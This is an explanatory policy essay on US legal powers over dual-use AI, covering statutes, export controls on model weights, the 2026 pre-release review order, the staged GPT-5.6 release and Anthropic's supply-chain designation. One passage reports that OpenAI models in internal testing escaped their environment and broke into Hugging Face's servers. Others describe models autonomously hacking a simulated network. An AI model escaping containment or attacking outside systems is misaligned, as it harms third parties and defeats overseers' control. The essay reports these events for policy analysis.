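# Governing dual-use AI: which powers over exports, misuse and access need a statute

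## What is dual-use AI, and when does a government need a statute to govern it?

Dual-use AI systems can serve legitimate purposes but can also be used to cause serious harm, such as through cyberattacks or weapons development. The term comes from export control, where governments apply it to goods with both peaceful and military uses. U.S. federal law defines a dual-use item as one with both civilian applications and "military, terrorism, weapons of mass destruction, or law-enforcement-related applications". Almost any capable general-purpose model fits that definition, so the label alone does little to determine what a government may do.

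Much of the governance of dual-use AI so far has happened without new law. HSF Kramer (2026), a law firm, observed in July that American oversight of the most capable models increasingly relied on older legal powers and informal coordination. A company can agree to let officials test its model and can refuse customers it distrusts, but it cannot send those customers to prison. An agency that wants to stop a sale over the seller's objection needs statutory authority, which is power that a law passed by a legislature gives to an agency or official. Whether voluntary agreement is enough or a statute is needed depends on legal rules much older than AI and on a few technical facts about how models reach people.

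### A cyber example and a biological one

Computer security is the clearest case. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes tests in which the two OpenAI models broke into the network without human help in every completed run. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in every attempt. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre responded that organisations must reassess their resilience.

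In the spring of 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had a model called Mythos that could find and exploit software flaws. A criminal could use that skill to break into a company, and the company's security staff could use it to find and fix the same flaws first. Anthropic held back a general release and gave the model to selected private organisations, and later to the federal government, so that they could take precautions. *Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier, 2026) cites AISI's finding that Mythos could carry out a 32-step attack on a corporate network with some reliability, a job that would take people about 20 hours.

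AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that the testers had disabled the models' cyber safeguards for the Zero Energy test. The results therefore show what a model can do for someone the safeguards do not restrain, not what an ordinary customer would get. Much of the law in this field concerns who may use a model without those safeguards.

The evidence for the biological example is thinner. A model trained on genetic or protein data can help a laboratory design a medicine, but it could also help someone design a pathogen or toxin. In 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency, considered whether the government should restrict such models. NTIA's *Policy Approaches* gives the case for restrictions, which is that they might make biological weapons harder to design, make and use. But the Johns Hopkins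 Center for Health Security told the agency that no study had yet evaluated how much a model trained specifically on material such as the virology literature would add to a weapons effort. It also knew of no published evaluation of specialised biological design tools. Government testers do now look for such abilities, and AISI's research on more than 30 frontier systems includes chemistry and biology. The public case for controls is still firmer in cyber, because a tester can watch a model take over a network but nobody can responsibly run the equivalent biological experiment to its end.

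### Weights, access and the people involved

Training a model produces its weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Most commercial developers keep the weights on servers they control and sell remote access through a chat page or a programming interface (API) that other software can call. This lets them watch for abuse, refuse requests and close accounts. Other developers publish the weights for anyone to download. After such an open-weight release, the developer cannot cut off a user's access to the model or recall the copies.

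How much this matters depends partly on how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones. On cyber tasks, AISI found a narrower gap than the 6 to 10 months it measured in 2025, but cautioned that the result did not predict whether open models would match the more recent jumps in capability by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. If they do, a rule that covers only companies hosting models on servers they can switch off would delay access to such capabilities by only months.

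A model's size is a poor guide to whether it deserves attention. President Biden's October 2023 order on AI used the term "dual-use foundation models", and NTIA used it again in a public consultation, *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models With Widely Available Model Weights*. The category had a threshold of 10 billion parameters (roughly, the number of weights), but NTIA acknowledged that people were already making child sexual abuse imagery with models well below that size.

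The people and companies involved have roles that can overlap. A developer trains the model. A deployer offers the model, or a product built on it, to others. OpenAI is both for its own chatbot, while a software firm that builds a medical assistant on OpenAI's interface is only a deployer. An operator runs a dual-use model or receives its restricted abilities. Examples include a security company with access to a version that has fewer cyber safeguards and an engineer who can access the weights. Nearly everyone else is an ordinary user, who types requests into a finished product.

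Different legal powers apply to different parties. An export control applies to whoever sends a controlled item abroad, which for weights usually means the developer. Criminal law mostly applies to the user who commits the crime, while civil liability may extend to the deployer or developer. Vetting, which means checking a person's identity, background or purpose before granting access, concerns operators. The options NTIA listed in 2024 mixed these powers: bans on wide distribution of weights, export controls, licences for firms that receive weights, and limits on access to interfaces. A proposal "to regulate dual-use AI" can mean any of these, and each has a different legal basis.

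### The ladder of legal force

American law has several instruments for governing dual-use AI, and contract is the weakest. A developer's terms of service bind the customers who accept them, and the developer can close a customer's account or sue over a breach. The terms do not bind people who never accepted them, including a stranger who steals the model's weights.

The next option is agency guidance, which explains how an agency reads a law or plans to use its discretion. Companies often follow it to avoid a dispute with the agency. Guidance adds no legal duty of its own, and Congress lets agencies issue it through a simpler process. The U.S. Code ordinarily requires an agency to publish a substantive rule at least 30 days before it takes effect, but it exempts interpretive rules and statements of policy.

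An executive order is the president's instruction to the executive branch. It binds private companies only if some other source of law lets the president bind them. *New Executive Order Targets State AI Laws* (VanDruff and Gorecki, 2025) notes that the December 2025 order against state AI laws does not itself displace any state law. According to the research organisation LawAI, the order's statement of purpose indicates that Congress should legislate a national standard. Executive orders are also easy to undo, as when President Trump rescinded Biden's 2023 AI order in 2025.

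Regulations bind the public because a statute gives the agency power to issue them. For example, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the detailed rules on dual-use exports, rest on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). The Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how federal agencies operate, bars an agency from issuing a substantive rule or imposing a sanction except within the jurisdiction delegated to it "and as authorized by law". Statutes therefore take precedence over regulations, and the Constitution takes precedence over both, so a court could strike down a law against publishing model weights even if Congress passed it. Several groups argued to NTIA that the First Amendment protects the sharing of weights as it protects some source code, but other lawyers dispute this.

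### Where the president's power comes from

The leading case on the middle of this ladder is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). In April 1952, during the Korean War, steelworkers were about to strike. President Truman believed that a stoppage would endanger the troops, so a few hours before the deadline he ordered his Secretary of Commerce to take over most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. The companies obeyed under protest and sued. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled against the president, with three justices dissenting. Justice Black's opinion said that the president's power "must stem either from an act of Congress or from the Constitution itself". No act of Congress authorised the seizure, and Congress had considered an emergency power to seize plants in 1947 and voted it down. The Court also held that the president's constitutional command of the armed forces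 does not include taking private property to stop a labour dispute at home, a job it left to "the Nation's lawmakers".

Lawyers today rely at least as much on Justice Jackson's separate opinion in the case, which is less absolute. Jackson wrote that a president's action has the strongest presumption of validity when Congress has authorised it. When Congress has been silent, the action falls in a "zone of twilight", where the outcome may depend more on events than on legal theory. Presidential power is weakest when the president acts against the expressed or implied will of Congress. Jackson added in a footnote that earlier precedent had allowed Congress to delegate power over foreign affairs in looser terms than power over domestic ones. An administration that wants to restrain an AI company therefore has some reason to frame the problem as one of foreign access, where it has a broad statute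 and a tradition of judicial deference, even if its worry is partly domestic.

The same rule explains the wording of Executive Order 14409, the June 2026 order that set up a voluntary government review of the most capable models before release. The order invokes no statute and disclaims any mandatory licence. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (2026), an essay sharply critical of the administration, argues that the order could not lawfully have done otherwise.

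### A test in four parts

As a working test, these rules imply that a government function needs a statute if it compels an unwilling party, forbids otherwise lawful conduct, punishes someone, or gives access to records that the law restricts. If not, a voluntary agreement is usually enough.

Compulsion is on the list because an agency's demand is not binding by itself. Under the procedural statute, as reproduced by GovInfo, the government's publishing service, a court is to uphold a subpoena that a company contests only "to the extent that it is found to be in accordance with law". The bar on unauthorised rules and sanctions described above covers prohibitions and penalties, and conduct is a federal crime only if Congress has defined it as one. Closed records are on the list for a slightly different reason, which is that existing law keeps them closed and only law can open them.

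Four common cases show how the test works:

- Testing a model needs no statute while the developer hands it over willingly, and needs one as soon as the developer refuses.
- Blocking a sale needs a statute, because selling access to software is lawful until some law forbids it.
- Jailing a user needs a criminal statute, federal or state, that already covered the conduct when the user acted.
- Checking a criminal record needs a statute wherever the law closes that record to whoever is asking.

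The test's main weakness is that it looks at legal form. A government can have power over companies without a statute, whether they cooperate out of fear or self-interest. A company may agree to a request because it fears what the same officials could do to it under another power. Just Security describes a style of government that relies on controlling access to markets and money, in which formally voluntary schemes are backed by threats made elsewhere. For the AI order in particular, the essay finds that leading firms may instead join gladly, because a circle of government-approved partners protects their position.

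### Absent, stretched and unused statutes

People who say that "there is no law" on dual-use AI may mean that no statute exists, that an old one might cover the case, or that a suitable one exists but officials are not using it. The remedy depends on which they mean. If no statute exists, only a legislature can fill the gap. If an old statute might apply, the courts decide whether it does, and the answer is uncertain until they rule. If a suitable statute is going unused, officials need the staff and the will to apply it.

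A general licence to build or release powerful models is the best example of a power that existing statutes don't provide. LawAI's 2024 memo, *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, surveyed eleven groups of federal powers, deliberately including some unlikely ones, to see whether they could support a full system for tracking and licensing AI hardware, training and distribution. Its short answer was "no". Ball and Frazier, who favour voluntary testing, concluded two years later that the president probably could not force developers into a review system. Just Security, whose politics are quite different, expects courts to immediately block any permit scheme that lacks plausible statutory backing. These are forecasts about litigation, but agreement among writers with such different aims makes them more credible.

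They agree less about how much older statutes allow. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president steer industry for national defence, and its section 705 allows the government to gather information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". The Biden administration relied on the act in 2023 to make developers report on their training runs and safety tests. LawAI considered the public arguments against that use legally dubious, but granted that it was unusual, because past surveys under section 705 had covered an industry at a single point in time and the new reporting duty had no end date. Ball and Frazier read the same part of the act as a set of miscellaneous administrative provisions that gives no clear basis for compelled vetting. The two positions are closer than they look, because LawAI was defending a duty to hand over information about a model, whereas Ball and Frazier were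 asking about a duty to hand over the model itself. A power to inspect a company's "books, records and properties" supports the first duty much more easily than the second.

The Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) is the old statute that the government has stretched in practice. In June 2026, officials used export controls to force Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models out of public access. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank that is critical of the administration's approach, called the step unprecedented.

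Unused and overlooked powers deserve more attention. For more than 30 years the Export Administration Regulations have prohibited anyone from exporting American software or technology that they know will support a missile or a nuclear, chemical or biological weapon. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that these "catch-all" controls already cover help given through a language model. The Defense Production Act also lets the president approve voluntary agreements among competitors and shields them from antitrust suits. LawAI suggested that AI companies could use such agreements to share safety information or even to set a common pace of development. The act's power to allocate materials and facilities has not been used since the end of the Cold War, perhaps because nobody is sure how far it extends, so it can be hard to tell whether a power is merely unused or its scope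 is in doubt.

An unused statute can also count against a government that acts without it. By 1952 Congress had already provided ways for the government to take over a plant, each with its own conditions and procedures. The Truman administration dismissed one of them as "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming" for the crisis. Justice Jackson treated those statutes as evidence that Congress had already legislated on the subject, and concluded that the president could not justify choosing another route by claiming that Congress had failed to act.

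## What can be done by agreement, purchasing and request?

Developers do most of the daily work of preventing misuse of dual-use models, and they need no statute to do it because they own the servers and write the terms of use. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, a model announcement from summer 2026, describes several layers of protection. OpenAI trained the model to refuse prohibited help with cyberattacks. Separate programs called classifiers check its output for cyber and biological misuse as it appears, and in higher-risk cases the system can pause while a larger model reviews the conversation. Flagged activity can also trigger a review of the whole account, which helps OpenAI tell a persistent attacker from a security researcher who asks similar questions.

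The company decides how strict these measures are. OpenAI wrote the scale for cyber risk, ran the assessment, and judged that GPT-5.6 Sol fell short of the "Critical" level because, in tests on two web browsers, the model found bugs and parts of an attack but built no complete working exploit. OpenAI also conceded that the safeguards would sometimes block legitimate security work.

Safeguards aimed at customers do little about accidents inside the company. In July 2026, OpenAI models in internal testing escaped their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), from the nonprofit's lawsuit seeking government records, praises the public reporting that followed. OpenAI published a 37-page report within about six weeks, and two outside groups that had investigated the incident published their own analysis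 the same day. The episode counts in favour of voluntary disclosure, although OpenAI chose the outside groups itself.

### Testing agreements and contract terms

The main government tester is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the Commerce Department. In August 2024 its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release. CAISI has no power of its own to demand access to a model, but voluntary testing can still produce results. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that CAISI had found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, and that OpenAI's engineers had fixed them within one business day.

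The parties decide what the public learns from such tests. In *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*, Hsiao (2026) relayed press accounts that the administration had told the testing body to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do. No agreement between a company and an agency gives a third party the right to object to such an order.

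The government can also set conditions as a customer. A July 2025 executive order against "woke AI" told agencies to require truthfulness and ideological neutrality in their contracts for language models, and to charge the vendor for removing a model that fails to comply. Agencies could likewise require security tests, incident reports or background checks on a vendor's staff. These terms apply only to companies that want the government's business. They can also serve purposes unrelated to safety, and the Center for American Progress cites the "woke AI" order as an attempt to control what models may say.

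Some voluntary schemes need a statute to protect those who cooperate. In July 2026 the White House launched GOLD EAGLE, a voluntary clearinghouse in which companies and agencies coordinate to find and fix software flaws. Companies that share information about flaws may worry about being sued, and the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 limits their liability for doing so. Protect Democracy recounts that this protection lapsed for about six weeks in the autumn of 2025 and was due to expire again on September 30, 2026. A senior official admitted that without renewal "this effort is fundamentally challenged".

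### Executive Order 14409, step by step

The Next Web reported that the draft order President Trump rejected in May 2026 proposed a mandatory 90-day review before release. The order he signed on June 2, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), has a voluntary process instead and covers only cyber capabilities. A model that could help design a pathogen but not break into a network would fall outside it.

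Under the order, a group of agencies must first build a classified benchmark for "advanced cyber capabilities" and set the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) makes the decision after consulting other officials. Since developers cannot see the threshold, the law firm Latham & Watkins advised those with strong cyber models that they should expect to have to ask the government whether their models are covered. De Mooy (2026) argues in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that this much secrecy is unnecessary. For decades, export rules have included public thresholds, such as encryption key length, while officials kept their assessment methods secret.

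Under the order, a developer may give government officials access to a covered model for up to 30 days, subject to rules on confidentiality, security and intellectual property. The order counts these days back from the date on which the developer plans to release the model "to other trusted partners", not from public release, as press accounts usually describe it. It sets no limit on how long those partners may then have the model to themselves. De Mooy points out that the order also leaves open when the 30 days start, what would justify an extension and what happens when the period ends.

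The developer and the government then "collaborate" to select the trusted partners, who get early access so they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. The order gives no criteria for choosing the partners.

Finally, nothing in the order's section on frontier models may be read as authorising a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This limits what officials can claim to do under that section, but it does not stop an agency from using its powers under other laws, which a later clause expressly preserves. The Commerce Department therefore did not breach the order's wording when it used export controls against Anthropic ten days after the signing. The Center for American Progress calls that step a stark contradiction of the order, which is fair as a comment on the policy but not on the text. The order also creates no right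 enforceable in court, so a developer could not sue to hold the government to the 30 days.

### The unpublished framework

Officials finished the detailed framework by their deadline of August 1, 2026. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (Axios, 2026) reported that the administration planned to show the text only to participating companies, and that it was unclear whether any foreign government could be a trusted partner.

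Unnamed people familiar with the text are the source for what is known about the framework's coverage. *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026, *The Wall Street Journal*) reported that the framework applies only to closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities. It would therefore probably cover OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but might not cover Meta or SpaceX, which also develop AI. Ramkumar reported an exemption for open models made by American companies, while *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported one for open models in general. Both versions exempt models that nobody can recall after release.

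Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups wanted the framework published, and that open-source developers had mostly missed the preview given to the largest companies. A newcomer cannot plan for rules that only its established rivals have read.

Protect Democracy sued on September 1 to obtain the framework's text. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the government declined to hand over the key documents despite an agreement with the group in September. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), a blog's summary of the government's index, reports that the framework is a seven-page document dated July 31. The government withheld it partly under the exemption for national security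 secrets, which covers only properly classified material. In August, however, a White House official had suggested to reporters that the framework was unclassified and that the administration just did not intend to publicize it. Asked for records of the framework's legal authority, the government pointed to a draft executive order from May and withheld that too. The blog found no court ruling on these refusals.

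### How OpenAI released GPT-5.6

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone at once in late June, about two weeks after the government forced Anthropic's models off the market. Instead, it began on June 26 with a preview for around 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI said the government had requested the limit. Its announcement described the companies as partners "whose participation has been shared with the government", but Axios wrote that the government had approved them. In a staff memo quoted by The Information, chief executive Sam Altman also wrote that the government would be "approving access customer by customer".

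OpenAI complied, but wrote that such a process should not become the long-term default because it kept the best tools from users and cyber defenders. The company said it agreed because a short delay looked like the surest way to a broad release within weeks. Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI described its position as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's.

CAISI then ran more tests, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On July 7 a source told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the administration had given the company a "green light". OpenAI released the model to the public on July 9, 13 days after the preview began.

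### Is this licensing in practice?

Many observers think the US now has a de facto licensing system for AI models. The Center for American Progress argues that the secret framework, the action against Anthropic and the staged release of GPT-5.6 together amount to a licensing system that is "voluntary" in name only. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank with quite different politics, reached a similar view within days of the preview. Lee (2026) did too in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, after first wondering whether the government was singling out Anthropic.

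The White House rejects the description. "No such permission is required or granted," an official told Axios, adding that companies alone decide the timing and scope of a release. On this account, the meetings and tests were voluntary.

In law, a licence normally involves a rule that forbids an activity, an official who can lift the ban for a particular applicant, and a penalty for anyone who goes ahead without permission. No known rule forbade OpenAI from releasing GPT-5.6 on June 26. The White House is right on that point, and OpenAI would have broken no law by refusing the request.

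The evidence on whether companies need permission favours the critics, at least for the preview stage. It includes Altman's memo and the government's own index of withheld records. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, the index lists 28 messages to AI labs between June 25 and September 17, identifying the trusted partners "cleared" for early access to a covered model. The government explained that the names came from confidential customer lists it had received for national security purposes. That exchange is hard to reconcile with the claim that companies alone decide how widely to release a model. The White House could reply that the order openly provides for joint selection of partners, and that a company can decline to take part. But a company that does take part appears to need officials' approval for each early customer.

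The penalty is the hardest part to establish. The critics point to what happened to Anthropic and infer that OpenAI took note. That is plausible, but nobody has produced evidence of a threat to OpenAI, and the company's stated reason for agreeing is also believable. Industry executives told Ramkumar that bypassing the review would be risky, particularly if safety concerns arose later. Some of that risk would exist without government pressure, since a company that skipped an offered test and then had a disaster would look reckless to customers and courts.

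So the arrangement has less legal force than a licence but nearly the same effect on the few companies it covers. In one way it is worse for them than a real licence. The Foundation for American Innovation complained in June that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get approval. The critics mostly accept the aim, but they object to unpublished standards and to how much depends on the goodwill of one administration. De Mooy considers pre-release security review reasonable in principle, and the Center for American Progress allows that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

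### When a request becomes coercion

Officials may ask, argue and criticise, but they may not use threats to suppress speech that they have no power to ban. The leading case is *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963). Rhode Island had created a commission to protect young people from harmful reading. The commission could not ban a book or punish a seller, but it sent distributors lists of titles it considered objectionable, thanked them in advance for their cooperation and reminded them that it could recommend prosecutions for obscenity. Police officers then visited distributors to ask what they had done about the lists. One distributor stopped selling the books, and four publishers sued. The Supreme Court rejected the state's argument that the commission only gave advice. It looked at how the notices worked in practice and found a system of informal censorship that gave publishers neither a hearing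 nor prompt review by a judge.

The Supreme Court updated the rule in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024). The National Rifle Association alleged that Maria Vullo, New York's chief financial regulator, had offered to be lenient about an insurer's unrelated violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. The Court unanimously held that the alleged conduct, if true, violated the First Amendment. Judges must ask whether an official's conduct, in context, could reasonably be understood as a threat of government action meant to punish or suppress speech. They consider the official's words and tone, whether the official has regulatory power, whether the recipient perceived a threat and whether the official mentioned consequences.

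The known facts about GPT-5.6 would make a mixed case. OpenAI described a request and its own reasons for agreeing, and did not mention consequences. But the government had just used regulatory power against a competitor, and executives plainly saw danger in refusing. A court would also have to decide whether releasing a model counts as speech, and whether officials wanted to suppress its message or only to delay a security risk. If their motive was security alone, *Vullo* would help the company very little.

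It is also unclear who would sue. A company that wants good relations with its regulator has reason not to. A customer who lost early access could try, but in *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), a case about government pressure on social media platforms, the Supreme Court turned away users who could not show that their losses were caused by officials rather than by the platforms' own judgment. OpenAI's public explanation of its choice would make that harder to show here. The law on coercion therefore protects best against crude threats to a company that is willing to sue.

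### The Defense Production Act as a lever

An administration that wants to do more than make requests can look for authority in an older statute. In 2023 President Biden issued an order under the Defense Production Act that required developers training models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations to report on their training runs, their safety tests and the security of their model weights. In September 2024 BIS, the Commerce office that runs export controls, proposed a rule to make these reports quarterly. President Trump ended the duty by revoking Biden's order on his first day back in office, and BIS never finished the rule.

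The duty had a contested basis in statute, yet it ended as easily as a voluntary programme would have, because the act allowed the president to collect information but did not require him to. That power remains, and De Mooy mentions the act as the one way the government might force companies to submit models for review. Ball and Frazier doubt that it goes that far.

In February 2026 the Pentagon considered using the act for another purpose. The Associated Press reported that officials, in a dispute over the military use of Claude, had warned Anthropic that they might invoke the act or label the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the threats contradictory, since the first implied that Claude was essential to national security and the second that Anthropic endangered it.

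### The supply-chain designation

Anthropic asked for assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused to accept any restrictions. Such a disagreement ordinarily ends with no contract, but procurement law also lets officials exclude a supplier whose products an adversary might sabotage or subvert. The Pentagon designated Anthropic as such a supplier under two laws, one specific to defence and one that covers federal agencies more generally, and Anthropic challenged the designations in separate courts.

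In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one of the two designations was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, but on September 25 a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. HSF Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026) explains that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026) reports that on October 13 the company asked the full court for a rehearing. As of mid-November the appeals ruling stood. Because the two designations rest on different laws, the company can win one case and remain excluded under the other.

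Each side has a serious argument. A military commander has good reason to avoid a tool whose maker could restrict or change it during an operation, and no supplier has a right to a government contract. Anthropic argues that the government used a power meant to counter sabotage to punish a company for the terms it proposed. If the government's reading prevails, it will have implications beyond defence, because nearly every developer of a closed model can update it and enforce terms of use. The same reasoning could apply to any of them that displeased the Pentagon.

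### What agreement cannot do

An agreement cannot bind a developer that refuses to sign. The order provides no penalty for declining to take part, and the framework reportedly exempts open models. A cautious developer that accepts a delay may therefore lose customers to one that does not. Officials can use export or procurement law to apply pressure, but they are then relying on a statute and are subject to any limits Congress put in it.

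Agreements also last only as long as the people involved want them. The president ended the 2023 reporting duty by signing an order, and officials could reportedly stop CAISI's public reports with an instruction. The present framework could end as easily, since no law requires the government to keep it. Companies are also free to loosen their safeguards or revise their terms when caution would put them at a competitive disadvantage.

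Outsiders have the weakest position. De Mooy notes that when Anthropic's models went offline in June, its customers discovered that a government decision could cut off access to a critical supplier without warning, published criteria or a defined way to restore it. She proposes that developers should receive written reasons for an adverse decision and be able to appeal to another authority. This would not help a hospital or a small security firm that wanted early access and did not get it. Such an organization might not know whether the developer left it off the list or officials removed it. To appeal, it would first have to find a government decision to challenge, and the White House says the companies make those decisions.

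## Can the government control the export of model weights?

The government can control the export of closed model weights without a new statute, because Congress has already given the Commerce Department broad and permanent power to require export licences. Developers cannot decline a licence requirement as they can a testing agreement. In January 2025 BIS, the department's export control office, put the weights of the most capable closed models on its control list. It never enforced that rule, and it removed the entry on November 19, 2026, so no rule now specifically controls the export of closed weights. Published weights fall outside the regulations altogether because of an exclusion that BIS wrote and could try to narrow.

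### Which items the law covers

When earlier export control statutes expired, presidents kept the regulations in force under emergency powers. ECRA has no expiry date (Congressional Research Service, *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act*). Akin Gump's *The Export Control Reform Act and Possible New Controls* (2018), a law firm's account from the month after ECRA passed, describes the act as mostly codifying existing BIS policy.

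ECRA defines both items and exports broadly. In the U.S. Code's *War and National Defense* (2021), it directs the president to control exports of "items", which are commodities, software and technology. Technology includes information "necessary for the development, production, or use of an item". Model weights fit that description fairly easily, because a model can't run without them. An export includes any transmission out of the country "in any manner", so uploading a file to a foreign server counts, just as shipping a disk does. No sale is required, because ECRA applies its controls even where the exporter acts from a "voluntary decision". The definition also covers some releases to foreigners inside the United States, known as deemed exports.

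ECRA limits what officials may use this power for. They must first consider the effect on the American economy, and may restrict an item only as far as necessary to protect national security or further foreign policy. The listed purposes include keeping items out of weapons of mass destruction programmes and away from people who intend to disrupt critical infrastructure. These two purposes cover the biological and cyber risks of dual-use AI quite well.

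The EAR implement the statute. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, they apply to everything located in the United States and to American-made items anywhere in the world. They also apply to some foreign products that contain enough controlled American content or are made with specified American technology. So an American developer's weights remain subject to the EAR on a server in Singapore, and sending them from there to a third country is a "reexport" that may need its own permission.

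### From classification to a licence

An item can fall under the EAR without needing a licence. The exporter must first classify it on the Commerce Control List. Each entry has a five-character control number, such as 4E091, in which the 4 stands for computers and the E for technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) chose to treat weights as technology rather than software, which has the letter D. An item that falls under the EAR but matches no entry is labelled EAR99. Exporters usually classify their own products, but they can ask BIS for a ruling under the procedure in its *Applications (classification, Advisory, and License) and Documentation*.

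The exporter then checks the destination, the recipient and the intended use. A list entry sets out which countries the item needs a licence for and why. EAR99 items can go to most places without a licence, but the exporter still needs one for embargoed countries, for companies on the government's restricted lists and for uses such as weapons programmes. BIS can also send a single company an is-informed letter requiring a licence for a particular transaction.

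Even when a licence is required, an exporter can go ahead without applying if it meets the conditions of a licence exception, which is a standing permission. Otherwise it applies to BIS, which consults other departments and follows a published policy for that type of case. If the policy is a "presumption of denial", the applicant should expect a refusal unless it can show why its case is different.

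The penalties are heavy enough to make companies cautious. Anyone who wilfully violates the controls faces a fine of up to $1 million, and an individual can also go to prison for up to 20 years. BIS can impose civil penalties without proving intent, up to $300,000 per violation (adjusted for inflation) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. It can also revoke a company's licences or bar it from exporting, which could hurt a developer with customers around the world more than any fine.

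### Public comment and judicial review

Most federal agencies must publish a proposed rule and consider the public's comments before they bind anyone, and companies can sue if the result is unreasonable. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has more freedom because the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) exempts functions carried out under it from most of the Administrative Procedure Act. The exempted provisions, listed in the U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure* (2024), include those on notice and comment and on judicial review.

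The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) uses the exemption routinely. *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), a final rule from November, cites it to justify skipping prior notice and comment. Another rule that month, on advanced chips, took effect three days after BIS filed it for public inspection. BIS invited comments on the chip rule until January 2027, but companies had to comply in the meantime.

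The exemption is older than ECRA. The National Academies observed that the Export Administration Act of 1979 was the only major export control statute that exempted the Commerce Department from ordinary judicial review. The act softened the exemption a little by stating that Congress intended export rules to appear in proposed form, with a "meaningful opportunity for public comment", wherever practicable. The U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure and judicial review* preserves that statement, but ECRA's section on procedure dropped it. According to PolicyRisk's *Administrative Procedure*, ECRA's section does require the president to notify committees of Congress in advance, so legislators may hear of a new control before the companies it applies to.

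A company cannot sue BIS on the usual ground that an agency ignored evidence or failed to explain itself, but it can still argue that BIS violated the Constitution or went beyond what ECRA allows. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) reported in June that a customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada had sued over the order against Anthropic's models, partly on the ground that the order exceeded the government's statutory authority. A company that BIS wants to fine has more protection, because ECRA keeps the right to a formal hearing for civil penalties.

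### The short life of control number 4E091

In the last week of the Biden administration, BIS issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. Most of it concerned how many advanced chips each country could buy. A smaller part created control number 4E091 for the weights of what the text published by GovInfo calls "certain advanced closed-weight dual-use AI models".

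King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips* (2025) explains that the entry covered unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and required a licence for every destination. BIS would by default refuse applications for recipients headquartered outside 18 allied countries and territories, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan. Companies headquartered in those places could instead use a licence exception called AIA if they stored the weights in a facility that met American standards for physical security, cybersecurity and staff screening.

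Weights that a foreign company produced abroad could also fall under 4E091 if the company trained the model on advanced chips subject to the EAR, as nearly all the best chips were. Fine-tuning a controlled model or compressing its weights into a smaller file did not remove the controls. In its *AI Diffusion Rule*, the Bureau of Industry and Security also warned cloud companies that helping certain foreign-owned customers train a model of this size was a red flag for a possible illegal export.

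BIS had told companies to start complying with most of the rule on May 15, 2025, but on May 13 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* quotes the department's complaint that the rule was "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and would hold back American innovation. In April, seven Republican senators had argued that the rule would push other countries towards cheap Chinese substitutes. Supporters replied that strict controls would preserve America's advantage in computing power. These arguments were mainly about chips, but the decision not to enforce the rule also covered its control on weights.

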